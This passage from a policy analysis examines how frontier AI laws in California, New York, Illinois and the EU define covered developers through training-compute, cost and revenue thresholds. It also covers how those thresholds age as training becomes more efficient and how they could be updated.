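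The Illinois definition does not mention intention. The Illinois General Assembly's text applies to a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model", but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer halfway through a run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. The argument is respectable, though a court might reject it because accepting it would leave "initiates" with almost no effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

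Plans can also change during training. A developer might abandon a 1.2 × 10^26 run halfway, when it has used less compute than the threshold and no longer intends to reach it. Under California's wording, that model would apparently no longer make it a frontier developer, even if it kept the half-trained weights. Another developer might plan to stop at 9 × 10^25 and then extend the run past the threshold because the results were good. It would become covered when it decided to extend the run, and the only record of that decision may be an internal message.

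EU rules require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or being expected to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers reserve chips in advance for large training runs, so they usually know roughly how much compute they will use. A statute could similarly treat an approved training plan or a reservation of computing capacity as evidence of intention. The duty itself should begin when training starts, since there are no weights to steal or misuse before then.

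### Proving the figure

Usually only the developer knows the total. An outsider needs both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens to use the first formula, and companies with closed models tend to publish neither. Open weights reveal the number of parameters but not the amount of data. Outsiders can also estimate the total from reports about a company's chips and the length of a run, but they have to guess the utilisation, and the estimate may easily be wrong by a factor of two. Such an estimate can separate a model at 10^27 from one at 10^25, but it can't show whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

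The state laws do little to make developers disclose a model's training compute. SB 53 requires a frontier developer's public report to include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and lets the state office decide what else it must contain. The office could therefore demand a compute figure, but only from companies that already accept that they are covered. Illinois has the same problem. Its auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need, but only at a developer that considers itself covered and has therefore hired them.

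The EU requires more. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider's notification must include its compute estimate and the method behind it, and the Commission can request information, evaluate models itself and fine providers. These rules don't automatically verify the estimate, but they give the regulator a specific statement to check and let it hold the provider responsible if the statement is false.

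An American court could order a developer to produce the same kind of evidence once a lawsuit began. The most useful records would be the configuration of the training run, logs of tokens processed, saved copies of the weights and invoices for chips. Together they allow both calculations, and a large unexplained gap between the two results would suggest that something was left out. But a state Attorney General who wants to act before any harm occurs needs the information earlier, and would normally have to prove that the defendant is covered.

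Cloud companies hold some of the evidence independently of developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates their billing records as usable now, because they show the type of chip and the hours each customer used. These records do not cover a developer's own data centres, or a run that it spreads across several suppliers. Power meters can show that a large computing job took place, but not whether it was AI training or a climate simulation. The paper also describes chips that would keep a tamper-resistant count of their operations. They would need between 18 months and four years of development, then about four more years to become widespread, so a statute passed now could not rely on them.

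A duty of care could instead make the developer responsible for keeping evidence. Anyone who starts a run above, say, half the threshold would have to keep a compute log and give it to the Attorney General on request. If the log was missing, a court would presume that the duty applied. This would cost little, since a developer running thousands of chips tracks their use anyway. It would also deal with companies that keep quiet because they have decided the law does not apply to them.

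### Compute spent when a model runs

The totals above leave out inference, the computing a model does when it answers a user. The American definitions all refer to the computing power used "to train" a model. Ansari finds that the EU Act, the revoked executive order and the emerging British rules attach no obligation to inference either. Leaving out inference was a reasonable simplification in 2023, because a model's abilities then depended mainly on its training.

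Reasoning models such as o1 have weakened the link between training compute and capability, and agents weaken it further by working in loops, using tools and checking their own results. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that can compensate at inference. The paper doesn't measure that hundredfold gap, so the figure is better read as an illustration, but it is well established that more work at inference can make up for less training. A developer could stay far below the threshold and sell a product that performs like a covered model.

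Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. A dense model with a trillion parameters uses about 10^17 operations to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A billion such answers take 10^26, so a popular service could pass the threshold through ordinary use while the model's abilities stayed the same. The danger depends on how much computing a user can devote to a single task, which a developer often cannot know in advance, especially for an open-weight model.

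Ansari therefore keeps training thresholds as a first screen and proposes separate controls on inference. The September 2026 taxonomy sorts twenty of them into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates fifteen as deployable, in the limited sense that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. For a government acting within its own borders, it picks out seven as the main tools:

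- accounting for the tokens each request uses
- identifying customers and tracing their requests
- licensing access to each deployment
- filtering outputs
- restricting where a model runs
- limiting how fast a customer can use it
- switching a deployment off

Most of the ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

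These controls work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates none of them adequate against a state-level operator, and someone who fine-tunes a model can train it to get around several of the enforcement controls. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer avoids the controls that depend on a platform. Monitoring individual requests, which Ansari compares to surveillance of communications, also raises privacy problems that counting training operations does not.

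The taxonomy is useful for deciding what a covered developer should do, though it does not supply a number to replace 10^26 in a coverage clause. Under a duty of care, a court could ask whether the developer tested its model with the tools and the amount of reasoning users would foreseeably give it, and whether it used the controls its competitors already had in place. A disclosure law has no equivalent unless its drafters list such tests in advance.

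## Adding a test of cost or revenue

Each of the state measures combines its compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue, mainly to exclude small companies. Training compute gives some indication of what a model can do, but not of whether its developer can afford auditors, lawyers and a safety team. As computing gets cheaper, a compute threshold alone would start to cover small companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

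SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act used a test based on training cost. The three state laws now in place use one based on the developer's yearly revenue, which need not be related to the model.

### From training cost to revenue

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. (Fine-tuned models had a separate $10 million threshold.) Salaries and payments for data did not count. The bill valued the computing at average cloud prices, so a company that owned its data centres or had negotiated a discount could not use its own lower costs.

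The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had two cost tests. A frontier model generally had to cost more than $100 million in compute, and a "large developer" had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The second test usually added nothing, because a developer that had trained one such model had already spent that much. It mattered only for companies whose frontier models were all distilled from larger ones, since a distilled model qualified if it cost more than $5 million. A company spending just over $5 million on each model would have had to train 20 before the Act applied to it.

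SB 53 originally had no cost or revenue test. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual revenue above $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in a proposal for transparency rules. It presented the change as a response to the California working group, which had doubts about relying on compute alone. But the group had also advised against generic tests of company size, so its report supports adding a second test more than it supports using revenue for that test.

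By September the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. In its later analysis, the committee attributed the increase to opponents' concerns and gave no other reason for the number. The same round of amendments created SB 53's lower tier. Under the July amendments, a developer with a 10^26 model and revenue below $100 million would have had no obligations under the safety provisions. The September version required it to publish a basic report with each release and to report critical safety incidents. The changes therefore removed most of the obligations of a company with revenue of $300 million and added some for a company with $50 million.

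As enacted, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) adds together the gross revenues of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced New York's cost tests with the same wording. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this reduced the number of developers with the heavier obligations. Illinois followed, and the law firm Latham & Watkins calls the thresholds in the three laws "materially identical".

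| Measure | Money test | Period | Result of falling below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Compute for one model worth over $100 million at average cloud prices | Prices at the start of training | No coverage |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | Over $100 million for one model's final training run ($5 million if distilled), and over $100 million for all frontier models together | Prices at the start of training; no time limit on the total | No coverage |
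| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | Revenue over $100 million | One year | No coverage |
| SB 53, current RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Revenue over $500 million, with affiliates | Preceding calendar year | Lighter duties |

The money test has therefore changed in function as well as size. In SB 1047 it helped determine whether the bill applied at all, whereas in the current laws it determines how much a frontier developer has to do. In New York it also determines who can be fined. All frontier developers there must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalty clause in the State Senate's text names only large developers.

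### What 10^26 operations cost

A cost test requires an estimate of chip-hours and a price. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves at 40% utilisation:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour the run costs about $139 million and meets SB 1047's $100 million test, but at any rate below $1.44 an hour it falls short.

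Chip rental prices in late 2026 vary widely. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Its November median for on-demand rental was $1.60 an hour for a group of chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, and $5.45 for the newest group. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page from the chip-rental company Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 for the H100 alone and cites a market median near $3.39.

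Newer chips cost more per hour but finish a run sooner. If Nvidia's B200 performs 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 2.25 times as many as the H100 in the first example, the run takes about 30.9 million chip-hours and the break-even price is $3.24 an hour. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later.

| Chip | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Over $100 million? |
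|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.60 (median for its group, November 2026) | $111 million | Yes |
| H100 | $2.00 | $139 million | Yes |
| H100 | $3.39 (median cited by Narahari) | $235 million | Yes |
| B200 | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $71 million | No |
| B200 | $4.95 (six weeks later) | $153 million | Yes |
| B200 | $5.45 (median for its group, November 2026) | $168 million | Yes |

Because SB 1047 used prices at the start of training, it would not have covered a developer that began this run on B200s in early March, but would have covered a rival that began an identical run six weeks later, even though their models would have been equally dangerous.

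The result also depends on the numerical precision the developer uses in training. Chips can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as the 16-bit operations assumed here, and the bill counted both alike. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit could therefore nearly halve the cost of the run, from $139 million to about $70 million. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for a run of this size is also about $70 million, so on their figures SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained with just over 10^26 operations.

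### Who works out the cost

SB 1047 used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and the original RAISE Act likewise left the assessment to whoever did the training. A court would probably accept any reasonable estimate by the developer, even if the court would have estimated differently. Two companies could then carry out identical training runs, reach opposite conclusions about whether they were covered, and both comply with the law.

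Developers would have had a lot of room to choose which prices to use. "Average market prices" could mean the price of the chip the developer used or an average across chips. It could also mean the on-demand price or the price under a long contract, which is usually lower. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for nine types of chip and for rental terms from on-demand to five years. The original RAISE Act narrowed the choice by requiring average published prices in the United States, which would exclude confidential discounts. But it left more out of the total because it counted only the final training run. The July analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes the California working group's warning that monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers.

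Under a duty of care, a defendant could litigate all this before a court considered whether it had been careful. An agency could prevent the dispute by publishing an official price per operation every quarter, but $100 million would then correspond to a fixed number of operations for that quarter, and the cost test would become a second compute threshold that moves with the price of chips. A legislature that wanted a moving compute threshold could create one directly. SB 1047 let a state agency change the compute figure, but the law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the agency could not change the dollar figure, which rose only with inflation.

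Revenue is much easier to establish. Listed companies publish audited accounts, private ones file tax returns, and a developer knows last year's figure, at least approximately, before it starts a training run. A revenue test therefore does well by the criteria in SB 53, which directs California's Department of Technology, when it advises on updating the definitions, to prefer tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

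### Joining the tests with "and" or "or"

All these measures apply only when a developer meets both a compute test and a test of cost or revenue. A developer can avoid coverage by failing either test, and an Attorney General has to prove that it meets both.

If "and" joins the cost test to the compute test, whichever is harder to meet sets the threshold. At $2 an hour for the H100s in the example, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute test is harder and the threshold stays at 10^26. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test sets the threshold and the law doesn't cover a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. With "or", the threshold would stay at 10^26 at $1 an hour. At $2 an hour, the law would also cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, because its compute cost about $111 million.

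The choice between "and" and "or" matters more with a revenue test, because a developer can have high revenue and use little compute, or the reverse. "Or" would cover every start-up that passed 10^26 operations, which defeats the purpose of the revenue test. It would also cover every company with revenue above $500 million that had trained any foundation model, including a bank with a small model for sorting customers' letters. Some of that extra coverage could be useful, because it would include a leading laboratory's smaller models. But a drafter can achieve this more precisely by extending the duty to a developer's other risky activities once it has trained one large model, as in the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

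### Whom a revenue test misses and catches

A revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory with few sales, because money from investors is not revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and had no product on sale. Its founders said they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligent system. Even if all $3 billion earned 4% interest and the interest counted as revenue, the company's revenue would be only $120 million a year. Yet $500 million of that $3 billion would pay for about 3.6 × 10^26 operations on H100 chips at $2 per chip per hour.

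A laboratory that did this would be a frontier developer under the three state laws but not a large one, so it might have very few duties in practice. The basic public report is due only when a developer deploys a model, and a company that sells nothing may never deploy one. California requires only large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but internal use would be the main source of danger at a laboratory that keeps its models to itself. SB 1047 would have covered the same laboratory from before training began, because its test was based on the cost of the training run.

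The federal FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of this gap. Its upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory with no revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends.

The state laws count all gross revenue, whatever the company sells. Suppose a retailer with sales of $20 billion owns a 40-person AI company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 million from it. The AI company is a large frontier developer because its parent's revenue counts. This seems fair, since the AI company can spend perhaps $150 million on one training run and its parent can pay for an audit. A retailer that only experiments with smaller models is not covered because it never passes the compute threshold.

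Partial ownership is harder to deal with. A cloud company might own 30% of a laboratory, supply all its chips and appoint a director. The cloud company's revenue counts only if it "controls" the laboratory, and none of the three laws defines that word. A drafter could add a percentage, such as the 25% of voting shares that US bank holding company law treats as control. The affiliate rule also does not cover contracts between independent companies, so a laboratory could let an unaffiliated partner sell access to its model and record only its own share of the income as revenue.

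The laws classify a developer by its revenue in the previous year, so a company that crosses the line in mid-year does not become a large frontier developer until January. Suppose a developer has revenue of $200 million in 2027 and reaches $500 million in June 2028, on the way to $1.2 billion for the year. It can release its most powerful model in September 2028 without a published safety framework. It becomes large on January 1, 2029, probably before its accountants have finished the 2028 figures. In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the yearly audit requirement starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies, which in this case is April 1. Similarly, a company whose sales collapse remains large until the end of the following December.

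Fixing a company's status for each year has some value, because everyone can tell in advance who owes the duty of care. But a fast-growing company can fall outside the duty for most of a year while many people are already using its model. A drafter could shorten this delay by testing revenue over any 12 consecutive months. The test also needs a rule for takeovers. If the $20 billion retailer buys a laboratory in March, the current wording does not make clear whether the retailer's revenue from the previous year, before the two were affiliates, counts towards the laboratory's total.

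### Should small developers be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that many compliance costs are fixed. Writing a safety framework and hiring an auditor cost a company with revenue of $20 million nearly as much as one with $20 billion, so heavy requirements could protect the largest laboratories from competition. A duty of care imposes fewer fixed costs than a list of required paperwork, but a small company would still have to pay for legal advice and insurance, and one lawsuit by a state could put it out of business even if it won. A drafter can exempt universities separately. New York exempts accredited colleges in the state only for their academic research on AI models, but it fully exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

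SB 53's findings describe the companies to spare as "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test checks only whether a company is small. A company with little revenue that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may well be at the frontier, and its low revenue does not make the model safer.

Revenue is somewhat related to risk, because a company with large sales usually has many users, and more users mean more chances for someone to misuse the model. But a catastrophe may need only one malicious user. The relationship is weakest for open-weight models, whose developers may give away millions of copies and earn almost nothing from them. Revenue is also a poor guide to whether a company could compensate victims, since a laboratory with $3 billion in the bank can pay more than a loss-making company with sales of $600 million.

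A revenue test fits poorly with California's own instructions for updating SB 53, which direct the Department of Technology to recommend changes so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with billions from investors and no sales is well resourced in the ordinary sense, but a revenue test would leave it out. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 by a group under Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

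It would be better to use revenue only to decide who must meet fixed-cost requirements, such as yearly audits, and not who owes the duty of care. Every developer above the compute threshold would then have to take reasonable care, and a small one with a fairly harmless model could do so cheaply. If a legislature insists on exempting small companies from the duty itself, it could deny the exemption to any company that has earned or raised more than a set amount. A well-funded laboratory with no customers would then owe the duty, while a start-up with little funding and little revenue would still be exempt.

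## Keeping thresholds current as training becomes more efficient

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As developers spend more on training, more models pass it, including some well behind the best. And as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a dangerous model can stay below the threshold. A legislature would raise the threshold to limit the number of covered models, but lower it to keep covering the same capabilities.

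Experts have proposed both raising and lowering compute thresholds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Adopting both proposals would roughly swap the thresholds of the EU and the American states.

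### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A model that once took 10^26 operations will then need this much after t years:

compute needed = 10^26 ÷ g^t

The best-known estimate of g comes from Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. That is one and a half halvings a year, so g is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives the same yearly figure. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

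| Yearly factor (g) | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 (halving every eight months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The executive order that introduced the 10^26 figure was issued in October 2023, just over three years ago. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer today could match what 10^26 operations would have achieved then with about 4 × 10^24, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. At the highest rate, a 60-fold gain each year, a single H100 chip could match it in about two weeks. That is hard to believe, so the highest rate probably describes short periods or particular kinds of model, not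 a trend that a legislature could project over several years.

The formula holds a capability constant, but federal officials did not choose 10^26 operations as the point at which models become dangerous. For a duty of care, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability matters once that capability could cause serious harm.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later training. Scher also measured catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reach a capability with less compute once one developer has reached it. Unlike the leader, these followers know the capability is achievable and can train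 on data that the leading models generate.

Scher grouped models by their average score on ten benchmarks, then drew a line through the models in each group that set a new record for the least compute. The slopes ranged from about 2 a year in one group to about 30,000 in another. Their median was 16, and an average using Scher's own weights was about 60, so the choice of average accounts for most of the gap between those two headline figures.

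A commenter objected that the result depended on two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's broader complaint, that the method is too sensitive to choices that should not matter much, is harder to answer. Developers may also tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains. Scher's overall guess for the coming year is 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

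All these methods suffer from a lack of data. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and new models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. Ho and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that comparisons over short periods can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treated as a monthly trend, that would mean a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. More elaborate statistical models can avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. Epoch AI concedes that one of its models treated every laboratory's methods as equally good at any given time, and that correcting this could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

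A single value of g may not exist. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and from better balancing model size against the quantity of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10^15 operations, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Small developers might therefore gain less from better methods than large ones, in which case a fixed threshold would become outdated more slowly. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which may help small developers as much as large ones.

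Estimates from 2026 have not settled how quickly training is becoming more efficient. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about 6 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The estimate Tadepalli relies on most tracks the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

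Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a coverage clause, because the clause fails as soon as anyone can build a dangerous model below the threshold. But the catch-up estimates are the least reliable. A drafter could reasonably plan for the compute requirement to fall tenfold every one to two years, or by a factor of about 3 to 10 each year, and include a way to correct the statute if that proves wrong.

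### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave more direct evidence that the American threshold is out of date. According to IT之家, he said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and some with much less, including models that advanced the frontier. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. He added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

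In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the disclosure, backslashN (2026) says the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. A commenter there points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having passed the threshold, and guesses that they did.

If Anthropic's largest models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's SB 53, but it owes the law's release report only for new models above that threshold. A duty of care that applied model by model would have a more serious gap, since Anthropic would owe it for its largest models but not for highly capable models below the threshold released alongside them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's compromise, in which one large model makes the duty apply to the whole company, would close that gap for Anthropic but not for an equally efficient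 company that had never needed a training run of 10^26 operations.

McCandlish believes that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals, because Anthropic thinks its training is more efficient. Outsiders cannot check that comparison while the other laboratories keep their figures secret. Even so, Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence that 10^26 now misses some of the models a frontier law is meant to cover.

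### How many models pass the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how growing budgets would affect the number of covered models. They assumed the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and the 6.3-fold growth seen in training from 2017 to 2023, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assigned 40% of the total compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

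They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They also assumed that the year's largest run would use somewhere around 5% to 50% of all training compute. After 1,000 simulations, they reported these medians and 90% intervals:

| Year | Models above 10^26 by year's end | Models above 10^25 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
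|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 45 (32–64) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 77 (51–119) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 117 (76–201) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 165 (103–306) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new covered models grows every year under a fixed threshold, but stays at about 14 to 16 a year if the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. They had used data from the same years to build the model, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be.

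Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the same projections as Crowell & Moring's briefing, including 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario gives 10 models by that date, and its aggressive scenario gives 80. The paper counts a base model and its later versions as one model, so a statute that treated each substantially modified version as a new model would cover more.

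The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is unknown. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which has entries up to mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 but gives estimates above 10^26 for only two of them. It puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately estimates Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra.

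That makes four named models, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 may be too high, since Anthropic's McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. Four is well below 12, the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026, but it is a minimum based on incomplete public estimates. The true count could still be lower than they expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies had stopped seeing enough benefit from larger pre-training runs, and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to doubts about such runs.

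A threshold that covers many models is a bigger problem for a regulator that must examine each one than for a duty of care, which a court applies only when someone sues. The number of developers covered also matters more under a duty of care than the number of models, since one company can use the same safety team and security for ten models. Applying a lower threshold only to large companies, as Anthropic proposes, would keep it from reaching many small developers. For now, the greater risk is therefore that the 10^26 threshold covers too few of the most capable models.

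### How a dollar test ages

A test of training cost becomes harder to meet as computing gets cheaper, even if the dollar figure never changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, while *From AGI to ASI* gives a long-run rate of about 1.5. At $2 an hour for an H100, the $100 million in SB 1047's cost test buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the compute per dollar grows by a factor of h each year, the amount after t years is:

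compute for $100 million = 7.2 × 10^25 × h^t

If the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, the amount needed to meet SB 1047's cost test passes 10^26 operations after about 15 months and reaches 2.7 × 10^26 after five years. At a factor of 1.5, it passes 10^26 in about ten months and reaches 5.5 × 10^26 in five years. Once the amount passed 10^26, the cost test would have been the harder of the bill's two tests to meet, so it would have set the effective threshold and kept raising it. The threshold would have risen even without inflation indexing, which at 3% a year would have added another 16% over five years.

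Meanwhile, better methods would have reduced the compute developers needed. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations will take about 5.5 × 10^23 after five years. Even with the slower growth in compute per dollar and no indexing, SB 1047's effective threshold would by then have been nearly 500 times that amount. The bill would have stopped covering new models of that capability long before then.

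Chip prices can also jump, as B200 rental prices did in spring 2026, which could have temporarily lowered the effective threshold. A drafter who wants the threshold to follow risk should therefore not tie it to chip prices. A revenue test avoids this problem because inflation and company growth change its effective level much more gradually.

### Ways to update the threshold

Legislators have several ways to keep a threshold current, and they can combine them.

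| Method | Speed | Legal certainty | Risk of capture by industry | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency regulation, as in SB 1047 | Several months to a year | High once the rule is final | Moderate; the agency depends on developers for data | None under SB 1047, because of the veto |
| Yearly advice to the legislature, as in SB 53 | About a year after the advice, if legislators act | High | High, because companies can lobby against each change | First advice due by January 1, 2027 |
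| Amendment by the European Commission | Several months | High once the change takes effect | Moderate | None; the threshold is still 10^25 |
| Automatic formula | Immediate | Low unless an agency publishes the result | Low, but the largest developer can move the figure | None known in an AI law |
| Designation of individual models | Potentially weeks | High for a designated model, low for others | Moderate to high, because one company has a lot at stake | None known below the EU threshold |

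**Agency regulation.** SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards. A new Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry and open-source developers, would have had to approve the rules. The board would have brought in expertise but also given the companies facing regulation some influence over who was covered. Ordinary California rulemaking allows at least 45 days for public comment and must normally finish within a year of the first notice.

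US export controls show how quickly a motivated agency can react. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just under those limits, and the department rewrote them in October 2023. A year is fast for a regulator, but in that time the compute needed for a given capability may fall by a factor of 3 to 10.

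Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on changes to the law, but these take effect only if legislators pass a bill. If they act on the January 2027 recommendations in that year's session, the new threshold will ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Developers would have plenty of notice, and elected representatives would remain responsible for deciding who owes the duty. But legislators would be open to lobbying each time they updated the threshold, as the fivefold increase in SB 53's revenue threshold during its passage suggests. New York and Illinois would have to amend their laws separately, so the three states could end up with different thresholds.

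Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Kumar and Manning point out that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act does not give a formula for deciding by how much. A US state would have trouble copying the legislature's right to object. The Supreme Court struck down the federal legislative veto in 1983, and a state court might do the same under its own constitution. The state could still let an agency amend the threshold within limits set by the statute.

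Kumar and Manning suggest a threshold that adjusts automatically. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would identify the largest training run so far and cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. When the largest known run was Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27, would have nearly doubled that threshold. A rival's planned run of 7 × 10^25 would then no longer have been covered, because OpenAI had chosen to train a larger model. The regulator would also need reliable figures from the largest developers, which usually keep them secret.

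Tying the threshold to the largest training run keeps the number of covered models stable, but it makes the efficiency problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The threshold would rise at the same rate while developers needed less compute for the same capability. The formula would set today's threshold near 10^26, which would also exclude most of the Claude models released this year.

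A formula could instead divide the threshold by a fixed factor each year, but any error in that factor compounds. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 with a factor of 3, and to 10^23 with a factor of 10. The wrong factor could leave out dangerous models or impose the duty on thousands of harmless ones, so an agency should review the threshold each year.

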